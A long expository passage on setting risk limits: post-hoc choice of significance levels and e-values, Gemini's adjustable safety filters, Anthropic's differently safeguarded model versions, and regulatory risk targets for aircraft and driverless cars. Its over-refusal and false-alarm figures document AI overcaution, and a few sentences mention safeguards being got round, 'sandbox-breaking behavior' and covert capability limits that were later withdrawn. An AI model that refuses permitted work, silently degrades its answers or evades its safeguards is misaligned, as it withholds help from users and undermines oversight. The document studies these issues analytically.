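A user who sets a tolerance of 1% and then finds that the classifier flags half of all benign tumours may well want to try 2%. That can be reasonable, since nobody can weigh safety against usefulness without knowing how much of one they must give up for the other. However, the guarantees described so far assume that the user chose the limit without looking at the calibration data.

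The damage from choosing the tolerance after training is easiest to calculate for the failure probability. Suppose a company tests a system that breaks its limit. The test produces a *p-value*, the probability that a system over the limit would give results at least as reassuring as those observed. In the simplest case, such a system's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the company fixes the failure probability at 5% and passes the system when the p-value is 5% or less, a system over the limit passes 5% of the time.

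Now suppose the company looks at the p-value first and reports the strictest of 1%, 5% and 10% that the system passes. Dividing the chance of each wrong claim by the error rate claimed gives its share of the *error ratio*, which is 1 when a company uses a single level fixed in advance:

| p-value | Chance for a bad system | Failure probability reported | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
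| 1% to 5% | 4% | 5% | 0.8 |
| 5% to 10% | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Above 10% | 90% | none | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.3 |

The expected error ratio is 2.3 instead of 1. A bad system still passes only 10% of the time, so a reader who treated every certificate as a 10% one would not be misled, but people who rely on the stronger certificates would be. Suppose people use a system more widely the stronger its certificate, so that a wrong 10% certificate does 10 units of harm, a wrong 5% certificate 20, and a wrong 1% certificate 100. Fixing any one level in advance gives an expected harm of 1 unit, but choosing the level afterwards gives 2.3.

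Hemerik and Koning (2024), in *Choosing alpha post hoc*, derive the ratio for two levels a and b, where a is the stricter, as 1 + (b − a)/b. For levels of 0.5% and 5%, it is 1.9. If a researcher may report any level, however small, the expected ratio is infinite. They argue that significance tests work in practice because nearly everyone in a field uses the same level, which leaves no room for choosing afterwards. This is an advantage of the 5% convention, even though the number is arbitrary. Their simplest remedy is to register the level before the experiment.

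Registration fails when circumstances change. Grünwald (2024), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, imagines a vaccine trial meant to decide whether to vaccinate everyone over 60. The result is much stronger than expected, and the virus is spreading faster, so officials consider vaccinating everyone over 40, or the whole population. If the vaccine does not work, the loss is five times that of the original plan for the over-40 campaign and 25 times for the whole population. If officials use the p-value to choose among the campaigns, the expected loss is 2.6 times the permitted amount. If the evidence also influences which options they consider, the figure in his example rises to 3.

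Changing the tolerance causes similar problems. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, describe an analyst who asks for answers that are right 95% of the time, finds that most of them list both possible outcomes, and wants to accept 80% instead. One solution is to choose the level using a separate part of the data, which leaves fewer records for everything else.

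Sarkar and Kuchibhotla's own solution is a high-probability guarantee that covers every tolerance at once. The user fixes the failure probability and can then change the tolerance freely. In the simplest version, covering every tolerance widens the margin for error only slightly. With 10,000 calibration cases and a failure probability of 5%, the margin is 1.22 percentage points for a single tolerance and 1.36 for all of them together. Both margins are too wide for a limit of 0.1%, and a margin that small would take about 1.8 million cases. They recommend a more complicated method whose margins shrink for very strict limits.

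### What e-values repair, and at what cost

An *e-value* measures the evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It works like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis, at odds that give no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. In the safety test, the hypothesis is that the system breaks its limit, so an e-value of 20 means that a one-dollar bet that the system stays within its limit has turned into 20 dollars.

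A company using e-values may report a failure probability of δ if the e-value is at least 1/δ, for example 5% if it is at least 20 or 1% if it is at least 100. The company may choose δ after seeing the e-value. If it wrongly passes a system at level δ, the error ratio for that test is 1/δ, which is no larger than the e-value. A bad system's e-value averages at most 1, so the error ratio does too, however the company chooses δ.

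*Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (Koning, 2025) proves that this is the only way to get such a guarantee, because a p-value allows free choice of the level exactly when it is one divided by an e-value. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) adds that when there are more than two actions, or the losses depend on the data, every rule that controls the risk must be based on e-values.

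A simple repair of this kind for the three-level example is to divide each cut-off by 2.3. The company may then report 1% only if the p-value is at most 0.43%, 5% only if it is at most 2.2%, and 10% only if it is at most 4.3%. This makes the expected ratio exactly 1. In effect, the company has built an e-value that can only be 0, 10, 20 or 100.

This guarantee is of a weaker kind than the usual one. Among bad systems whose makers choose to report 1%, more than 1% can pass. In the three-level example, all of them do, because the company reports 1% only when the system passes at that level. Koning shows that a test that kept this share at or below the reported level, however the level was chosen, would never pass any system. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the new guarantee concerns an average ratio and that users should not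 read it as an error rate. The paper presents it as a complement to the old guarantee, with drawbacks of its own.

It also makes good systems harder to pass. In Koning's example, one noisy reading has an average of 0 under the hypothesis and 1 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 1. The e-value is the *likelihood ratio*, here the number of times more probable the reading is if the hypothesis is false. An ordinary test at 5% requires a ratio of about 3.14, while the e-value has to reach 20. If a safe system gives readings that average 1, its chances of passing at 5% are as follows:

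| When the company chooses the level | One reading | Nine readings |
|---|---|---|
| In advance (5%) | 26% | 91% |
| Afterwards, from 1%, 5% and 10% | 15% | 84% |
| Afterwards, from any level | 0.6% | 69% |

More data and a shorter menu both narrow the gap. Chugg and colleagues have also developed less conservative versions for large samples. An older alternative, alpha-spending, divides the permitted error among a few analyses planned in advance, so each is less likely to reach a conclusion. Grünwald cautions that for a very wide range of problems nobody has yet developed an e-value. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026), which uses e-values to decide when to trust a model, notes that badly designed ones lead to far too many abstentions, which can make a system useless.

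Other researchers have used e-values to let the user choose something more familiar than an error rate. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) points out that a doctor usually has time to consider only three or four diagnoses, while ordinary conformal methods may list a dozen. Its method fixes the length of the list and lets the error level vary from patient to patient. A companion paper, *Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025), estimates the average error level from the calibration data, so that the doctor can decide whether to trust lists of that length. The simple form of the guarantee is approximate and works best when the error level varies little between patients.

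Bai and Ramdas keep the tolerance fixed but let the user choose the action after seeing the data. They use e-values to certify a set of actions, and the user can pick any of them without exceeding the limit. This would suit a hospital whose regulator has set the tolerance but left the choice of action to its doctors.

### A slider for risk

Suppose a company gives users a slider, from cautious to bold, that shows the false alarms at each position. Users will move it until the false alarms look acceptable. If the figures come from the same cases that calibrate the system, choosing a position this way invalidates the guarantee shown beside the slider. The company can avoid this by calculating the figures from one set of cases and calibrating on another after the user has chosen a position.

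If the slider changes the failure probability, its range matters more than the number of stops. With three stops at 1%, 5% and 10%, the company must divide its p-value cut-offs by 2.3. A continuous slider over the same range raises the divisor to 3.3, and extending it down to 0.01% raises it to 7.9. If the slider has no lower limit above zero, no finite divisor is enough. Users can move a tolerance slider freely at a fixed failure probability if the company uses Sarkar and Kuchibhotla's guarantee and has enough data. The two sliders look the same on screen, so the label has to state which number the user is changing.

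The slider could instead let the user choose how many false alarms or possible diagnoses they can handle, with the system displaying the estimated risk. That is easier to understand, but the user's choice of convenience then determines the risk. A company could limit that risk by blocking slider positions where the estimate exceeds a fixed maximum.

A user who wants to change the tolerance months later can wait for new cases and calibrate on those without any correction. This would be slow for a screening programme, which would have to screen about 130,000 women to find another 999 cancers, and the old cut-off would stay in use until then.

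## Content filters in AI services: defaults, adjustable settings and fixed limits

AI companies already offer sliders of this kind. Google's AI Studio, a website where developers try out the company's Gemini models, has sliders that set how readily a filter blocks harassment, hate speech and other content. Moving a slider changes the cut-off on a separate classifier, which scores the user's prompts and the model's answers.

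The filter can block a request before the model answers it, or withhold the model's answer, if either scores at or above the cut-off. Filtering limits what people see without changing what the model tends to write, whereas a harm budget in training changes the model itself.

A cut-off applies to the score of each request or answer. It doesn't set a tolerance for total harm, because the amount that gets through also depends on what people ask. If a filter misses 10% of harmful answers, it lets through one harmful answer per million in a homework app where one answer in 100,000 is harmful. On a horror fiction site where one in 100 is harmful, the same setting lets through 1,000 per million.

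### What a Gemini customer can change

The customer here is usually a developer or company building an app on Gemini, not the person who reads the answers. Google's *Safety settings* lists five adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and attempts to get round the filters. For each one, the customer picks a level:

| Level | Content the filter blocks |
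|---|---|
| Off | None |
| Block few | High probability of being unsafe |
| Block some | Medium or high probability |
| Block most | Low, medium or high probability |

A company writing dialogue for a video game, for example, might allow more content that the filter rates as dangerous.

No customer can switch off the protections against the worst harms. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among these harms. So a company that turns off the filter for dangerous content still cannot remove the protection against help with weapons. Another fixed filter blocks answers that could expose sensitive personal data, such as bank account or national ID numbers. The company must also follow Google's policy on prohibited uses, whatever filter level it picks.

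Customers choose among settings described in words, but the filter's ratings are based on scores from 0 to 1. *Safety and content filters*, Google's guide to the enterprise version, shows sample outputs in which a probability score of 0.23 is rated negligible, 0.72 medium and 0.95 high. A company that wanted to set a numerical tolerance could collect these scores, have people label a sample of its own traffic, and use the labels to calibrate its own cut-off. The "Block none" setting returns the ratings without blocking anything, so that companies can do their own moderation, although Google restricts who can use it in the enterprise version. Google does not update the filter of a model it has already released, so the calibration would stay valid until the company changed models or its users began asking for different things.

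### Likelihood and severity

The standard version filters content by how likely it is to be unsafe, not by how much harm it could do. Google gives the example of two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get the higher probability, though many people would consider the second more severe.

Filtering by probability alone works poorly for rare and serious harms. An answer with a 95% chance of being a mild insult does less expected harm than one with a 5% chance of helping somebody poison a water supply, yet a filter based only on probability blocks the insult first. Fixed protections against the worst harms partly make up for this.

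The enterprise version also scores severity, and by default it uses both scores. According to Google, it blocks content when either score reaches the chosen level. With the filter on "Block few", two of Google's own examples would fare as follows:

| Content | Probability | Severity | Probability only | Both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly insult | High | Low | Blocked | Blocked |
| Historical account of violence | Low | High | Allowed | Blocked |

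Blocking content when either score is high catches unlikely but serious harms, but it also causes more false alarms for historians and doctors. It still blocks the friendly insult, which scores high on one scale. Multiplying the two scores would come closer to measuring expected harm and could let the insult through.

Google's sample code shows how the strictest level can misfire. The code tells a model to be as mean as possible and to list five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. At "Block most", the filter withheld the answer as harassment, although the insults targeted no person. The answer had a probability score of 0.72 and a severity score of 0.31, both of which count as medium. The answer would have appeared at "Block few".

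### Defaults

For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the adjustable filters are off unless the customer turns them on. In an earlier version of its guide, Google set the default at "Block some" for every category, and a later version gave "Block none" as the default for newer stable models in most categories. Google says it chose the current default because the models are safe enough for most uses without extra filters. That may be right, since a better-behaved model with a looser filter can let through less harm than a worse model with a strict one, but a customer can't tell from the setting alone how much harm gets through.

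The enterprise guide also contradicts itself about the default. It lists "Off" for recent models, but its instructions for sending requests still label "Block some" as the default. A company that relied on those instructions and left the setting alone would wrongly believe it had a filter.

Defaults matter because people tend to keep them. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that when a large American company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, who had to sign up. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues found a considerable average effect across 58 experiments on defaults. Most of this evidence concerns individuals' choices about money, health or shopping, and developers who write settings into code may pay more attention. But Google advises developers to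 adjust the filters only if their application consistently requires it, which gives them a reason to keep the default. So for many apps, the company that supplies the model has in practice chosen the limit.

### Why most blocks can be false alarms

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. Out of a million requests, the filter would stop 99 of the 100 harmful ones and block about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of its blocks would be false alarms.

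In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests it blocks, then

share of blocks that are false alarms = (1 − p) × f / [(1 − p) × f + p × c]

When harm is rare, the result depends mostly on how f compares with p:

| Harmful requests | Harmless requests blocked | False alarms among blocks |
|---|---|---|
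| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 99.98% |

A company that punished everyone its filter flagged would therefore mostly punish innocent people. Blocking a request is milder and may be justified even when 98% of blocks are mistakes. The filter in the example causes about 50 false alarms for each harmful request it stops, so it is worth having if stopping one prevents more than 50 times the harm a false alarm causes. Blocking help with a cyberattack on a hospital easily meets that test, but blocking a rude joke probably doesn't.

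The choice of cut-off depends on a different ratio, the number of extra false alarms for each extra harmful request caught. Suppose a looser setting of the same filter would catch 90% of harmful requests and block 0.05% of harmless ones. Moving to the strict setting stops nine more harmful requests per million and adds about 4,500 false alarms, or 500 for each extra catch. A customer who picks the strict setting treats stopping one harmful request as worth at least 500 false alarms, just as a limit on average harm in training implies how much helpfulness to give up for a given reduction in harm. Google gives no such figures for its four levels, so a customer would have to measure them on its own traffic.

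### One model, two sets of limits

Gemini's adjustable limits depend on the kind of app. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also varies its limits by who is asking. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

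The split exists because the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Its filters aim to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and to allow benign ones, such as debugging. The two groups in between are low-risk requests, which mostly help defenders, and high-risk ones, such as breaking into a system to test its security. Security firms do this every day with the owner's permission, and criminals do much the same without it. Nobody can tell from the text of a request which of them sent it, so no cut-off on a text classifier can separate them. Fable blocks high-risk requests for everybody, and Anthropic intends to keep doing so until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate.

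When Fable's filter blocks a request, a weaker model answers instead. For Fable 5.2, this is Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Each false alarm therefore does less harm, because the user gets a less expert answer rather than none. If that is a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, the company can accept ten times as many false alarms for the same total harm.

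Vetting lowers the proportion of requests that are harmful. If only one request in a million from approved organisations is harmful, the filter in the example would stop about one harmful request per million and block 5,000 harmless ones, so removing it would let through very little extra harm. The risk is then that an attacker gets approved and faces a weaker filter. Anthropic limits this risk by matching access to the work. A biologist in its life sciences programme gets looser safeguards for professional research, while Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that all other safeguards stay in place. Customers of its enterprise service can also use Mythos without vetting, but only inside a product that scans code for weaknesses and tracks whether they have been fixed.

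A limit that depends on a user's identity works only if the service can verify that identity. On 12 June 2026, three days after the first Fable model came out, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July. Anthropic's own tests had found that several weaker models, including other companies', could do what the researchers' report described. The company still added a classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

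Fable users at least learn when a weaker model has answered. In June, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had withdrawn hidden limits after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". People can't report a false alarm if they don't know a limit has affected their answer.

### Published rates of false alarms and over-refusal

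Anthropic set Fable's filters to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For Fable 5 the margin was larger than in any earlier launch, and in biology the company blocked almost everything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this on the ground that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while the filters improved. Many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. The company has since narrowed them several times:

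| Month in 2026 | Change | Effect that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 launches | Filters act in under 5% of sessions |
| August | Narrower biology filter | About 85% fewer biology blocks |
| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks per session in its coding tool |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 (60% in cybersecurity, 40% in biology) |

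If the September and November figures were comparable, cybersecurity blocks would have fallen by 84% in all, but they cover different sets of products.

None of these figures is a false alarm rate. The June figure includes every session in which a filter acted, even if it acted correctly. It also counts sessions rather than requests. If each request has the same independent chance of being blocked, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.5% of requests when sessions have ten requests each, and about 0.05% when they have a hundred. The later figures give only relative changes, so an 85% cut could be a fall from 4% to 0.6% or from 0.4% to 0.06%.

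A change in the rules also accounts for part of the fall. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for weaknesses in source code, which Fable 5 often was not, so some requests that the old filter blocked on purpose now get through. The count depends on what a company calls a mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not meant to block. Under that definition, blocking a security firm from testing a client's network with permission is not a false positive, even though the work does no harm, because Fable's filter is meant to stop it.

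Anthropic has published absolute rates for narrower filters. In 2025 its researchers reported that classifiers aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. In a test with synthetic prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. In January 2026 the researchers reported that an improved version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Even at that rate, by the arithmetic above, most blocks would be false alarms if one request in 10,000 were harmful, and requests for help with such weapons are probably much rarer.

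Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce usefulness. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two are the same model, so the safeguards probably account for most of the gap. Whenever the filter was triggered during the test, a weaker model took over. The gap would probably be larger on a test weighted towards cybersecurity and smaller on one made up of office work.

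A model can also refuse harmless requests without a filter, which researchers call *over-refusal*. XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, includes questions such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the prompts with its standard safety instructions and 14% without them. Recent models do much better. Anthropic reports very low rates of over-refusal for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the system card for their successors reports few refusals of benign requests on sensitive topics. However, Mythos 5.1, one of those successors, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A low over-refusal rate has to be considered alongside the rate of harmful answers, because a model that refused nothing would have no over-refusal.

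### Safety rules that arrive with the request

A customer could write out the limit in words instead of choosing one of four levels on a slider. Companies already do this through the *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its own chat website improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations. Changes to those instructions had largely dealt with a decline in how the previous version responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm. Some of the protection therefore comes from the website's instructions, and a business that builds its own service on the model has to write its own, which may be worse.

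In *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024), Jingyu Zhang and colleagues trained models to follow an authorised user's plain-language description of acceptable content. The models can adjust to a new description without further training. The researchers scored each answer by its helpfulness but made the score negative if the answer broke the description's rules, so a helpful answer that broke them scored worse than a refusal. The trained models followed new descriptions better than models that had only received the same text as a prompt.

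A filter can also follow written rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, classifies content according to a policy the customer writes, so a company can change its limit by editing the policy. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

A written rule gives the customer much more flexibility than a numeric threshold. "Allow realistic violence but no instructions for real attacks" is clearer to most people than a score of 0.72, but it implies no particular rate of harm, so the company would still have to label a sample of answers to find out how often the model breaks the rule. Rules about who may ask are weaker still, because the model can't check what users say about themselves. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Vetting an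 organisation before giving it access avoids relying on the model for that judgement.

### Which limits customers should be able to loosen

A single cut-off cannot suit a crime novelist, a children's tutor and a hospital. Adjustable filters let each of them allow content that the others would want blocked, and they know their own readers better than Google does. Adults also have a reasonable claim to decide what they read. That claim is strongest when the person who sets the filter is the one who sees the result. With Gemini, a business sets it, and the business may care more about complaints from paying customers than about the readers it upsets. Respect for adult choice would support letting readers set the filter themselves, at least for sexual or violent material that affects nobody else.

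The argument fails when the harm falls on outsiders. Someone who asks for help with a weapon puts other people at risk without their consent. Google's fixed protections broadly follow this distinction. Harassment and hate speech are harder to place, because they can hurt people who never use the app, yet customers can turn those filters off. One reason to allow this is that moderators, historians and novelists have to work with such material, and a single wrong answer usually does limited harm. But one missed request for help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic, so Anthropic accepted a high rate of false alarms in that area.

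Competition is another reason to fix some limits. Customers notice false alarms at once, while the harm from a loose filter mostly reaches other people later, so a company that loosens its filter can win business from one that doesn't. Some limits also depend on what rivals do. Anthropic wants Fable to find software weaknesses that other widely available models can already find, and to be blocked only from finding those they can't. This makes sense for one company, because refusing what is freely available elsewhere protects hardly anyone. But the limit is relative, like requiring a new insulin pump only to match the last one. If every company followed the same rule, a single careless release would loosen the limit for all of them.

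Anthropic has asked for regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most capable models, which would remove that pressure. Lawmakers would have to be careful about what they fixed. Anthropic changed Fable's filters four times in the five months after launch, and a rule that froze the June settings would still send people's questions about their blood tests to a weaker model. A regulator could instead set a maximum rate of harmful answers and let companies adjust the cut-off as their classifiers improve.

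## Automated driving and aircraft: a number fixed by a regulator

Decades ago, aviation regulators set a maximum rate of about one per billion flight hours for failures that would make an airliner crash. The manufacturer has to show that its design meets this limit before the aircraft carries passengers. Road regulators now have to decide whether to set a similar limit, because companies run driverless cars. The European Union suggests a number without requiring it, and the British government has so far decided against one.

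### One failure in a billion flight hours

The aviation limit started as an accident rate. In the past, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about 10% of them. *AMJ 25.1309*, guidance from Europe's former Joint Aviation Authorities, therefore allows new designs at most one serious accident from such faults in ten million hours. However, nobody could check a design against that total until engineers had analysed every system together. The guidance therefore assumes, "arbitrarily" in its own word, that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that would prevent a safe landing, and gives each an equal share:

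- 1 in a million × 10% = 1 in 10 million for all the failures together
- 1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion for each failure

The limit for a single failure depends on a guess about how many such failures an aircraft has. An aircraft with 500, each exactly at its limit, would crash five times as often as the regulators intended, and one with 20 would crash a fifth as often. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that Europe's aviation regulator plans to apply the same one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. An air taxi may have more or fewer than 100 ways to crash, so the same limit may imply a different total risk.

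Less serious failures may happen more often. Sassofia (2024), a training firm, reprints the regulators' descriptions of the terms they use:

| Effect of the failure | Term | Limit per flight hour | What engineers expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Remote | 1 in 100,000 | Unlikely on any one aircraft, but several cases across the type |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million | A few cases across the type |
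| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion | No case in the life of any aircraft of the type |

The limit in the last row applies to each possible failure separately. If airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of a type for 60,000 hours each, a catastrophic failure exactly at the limit has about a 6% chance of ever occurring. If all 100 failures were at the limit, that aircraft type would have about six crashes.

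### Calculating the rate from the parts

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers calculate the rate instead of testing for it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommended this approach in *AC 25.1309-1* (1982), because aircraft had become too complex for engineers to judge some failures from tests and past experience. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), designers should assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and the aircraft must still be able to land safely. They should also assume that further parts fail on the same flight, unless they can show that the combination is extremely improbable.

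Suppose an aircraft crashes only if two hydraulic systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

which is ten times better than the limit. The manufacturer can verify the rate for each system with a few hundred thousand hours of tests and service records, which is feasible.

Most of the difficulty is in showing that the two systems fail independently. If 1% of failures have a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fluid, the chance of losing both rises to at least one in ten million, a hundred times the limit. Undetected failures also raise the risk. If the second system is a backup that mechanics check only every 1,000 hours, it will be out of order about 0.5% of the time without anyone knowing, and the crash rate will be about 50 in a billion.

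Software does not wear out, so engineers cannot derive its failure rate from past breakdowns. The NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that nobody could measure rates this low by testing either. Aviation regulators instead require a strict development process, which is strictest for software whose failure could cause a crash.

The result also depends on how engineers classify each failure. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a faulty reading from one sensor could make the flight-control software push the nose down. Boeing had not classified this failure as catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would correct it within seconds. Two aircraft crashed after this failure, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

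### Europe's figure for driverless vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lets manufacturers seek approval for fully automated vehicles that are free of "unreasonable risk". It defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than that of a human-driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The limit comes from existing practice, as with the insulin settings.

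The number appears only in a footnote, where the Commission suggests that manufacturers could consider an "indicative" limit of one death per ten million hours of operation when they introduce a vehicle. The footnote cites EU accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars but does not show the calculation. A manufacturer may use another measure or method if it can demonstrate that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer therefore proposes its own criterion, and the approval authority decides whether to accept the evidence.

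This is the same figure as the aviation target for all system faults together, but it is a limit on road deaths, while the aviation target is a limit on accidents, each of which may kill hundreds of people.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, explains how to apply the number. It notes that the accident data behind the number do not show how well careful and competent people drive or what the best current technology can do, although under the regulation manufacturers are to consider both where data exist. The JRC also suggests tightening the criterion over time. Manufacturers may count injuries, collisions or the energy of impacts instead of deaths.

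The EU's limit of one death per ten million hours is stricter than the current American rate. Road crashes in the United States killed about 1.2 people per 100 million miles in 2024, which is about 3.6 deaths per ten million hours at an average of 30 miles per hour. Because the limit is set per hour, it allows slower vehicles more deaths per mile. City taxis averaging 15 miles per hour could have one death per 150 million miles, while motorway trucks averaging 60 could have one per 600 million.

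The regulation also includes pass-or-fail tests, and some of them allow a collision. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If something hides the pedestrian until late, the vehicle only has to cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March but did not change the footnote. It mainly adds requirements for cars that park themselves. Below a maximum speed of 30 km/h, these cars must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path, a limit of zero that could not be met at normal road speeds. The Commission also considers it appropriate to lift the cap of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, starting with self-parking cars.

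International rules have moved away from fixed numbers. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). Manufacturers must submit a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, and report how the vehicle performs in service. One of the officials who led the drafting told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety case and in-service reports than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

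### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the British government to write safety principles with two aims. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their use should make the roads safer overall. Ministers published a draft in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026).

The draft sets the standard at the minimum the Act allows, which is to be as safe as a careful and competent driver. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Roughly one in six British road deaths happens in a crash involving a driver over the alcohol limit, so leaving those drivers out makes the standard noticeably harder for a machine to meet.

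The Department considered a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, but rejected it, partly because self-driving fleets in Britain will be too small for some years to give statistically significant results. Collision rates also differ between types of road, and problems with some police forces' data make local comparisons unreliable. Crash figures would also come too late to inform the decision, since a minister has to authorise a vehicle before it has a record on British roads.

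The draft therefore describes behaviour. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with vulnerable road users. One requires developers to avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, so they could not make a car safer on average by making it safer for passengers but more dangerous for cyclists. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark for automated lane-keeping: a driver good enough to train as a driving examiner.

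Examiners can observe behaviour in a test, though not a death rate of one in ten million hours. But a car could drive perfectly for a week and still have a fault that kills somebody once in a million hours. The Department reasons that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will, as a group, be as safe as such drivers. That inference works fairly well for people, who tend to fail in familiar ways, but less well for software, which may handle a thousand junctions correctly and then misread an overturned lorry. The annual review of the whole fleet that the Act requires will therefore be an important check.

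The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September, and the government plans to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. Beyond the Vote (2026), which tracks parliamentary papers, reports that the government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027.

### How many hours it takes to prove a rate

If a vehicle causes deaths at an average rate of p per hour, and these occur independently, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−pT). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than p, a company needs enough hours to bring this chance down to 5%:

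e^(−pT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

The rule is the same as for the tumour classifier, with hours in place of cancers.

| Limit per hour | Hours needed with no failure | Time for 1,000 cars running 12 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | about 7 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | about 680 years |

One death raises the requirement for the EU's figure from 30 million hours to about 47 million, and two raise it to about 63 million. Even a car ten times safer than the limit has a 26% chance of at least one death in its first 30 million hours.

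In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, made the same calculation in miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than American drivers. The cars would also have to stay the same throughout, but developers update their software constantly, and strictly the count should restart after each update.

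Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published the most evidence. The British consultation cites two analyses of its cars, and Waymo has since released figures for a longer period:

| Analysis | Miles without a driver | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% for property damage, 92% for injury |
| Waymo, to January 2025 | 56.7 million | 85% in crashes with serious injuries |
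| Waymo, to September 2025 | 127 million | 91% in crashes with serious injuries or deaths |

At an average of 20 miles per hour, 127 million miles is about 6.4 million hours, roughly a fifth of the hours needed to show that the EU's figure is met, even with no deaths. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. The insurance study found two injury claims where human drivers would have had about 26, which implies a reduction of at least 76% with 95% confidence. The January estimate of the reduction in serious injuries is less precise, ranging from 39% to 99%.

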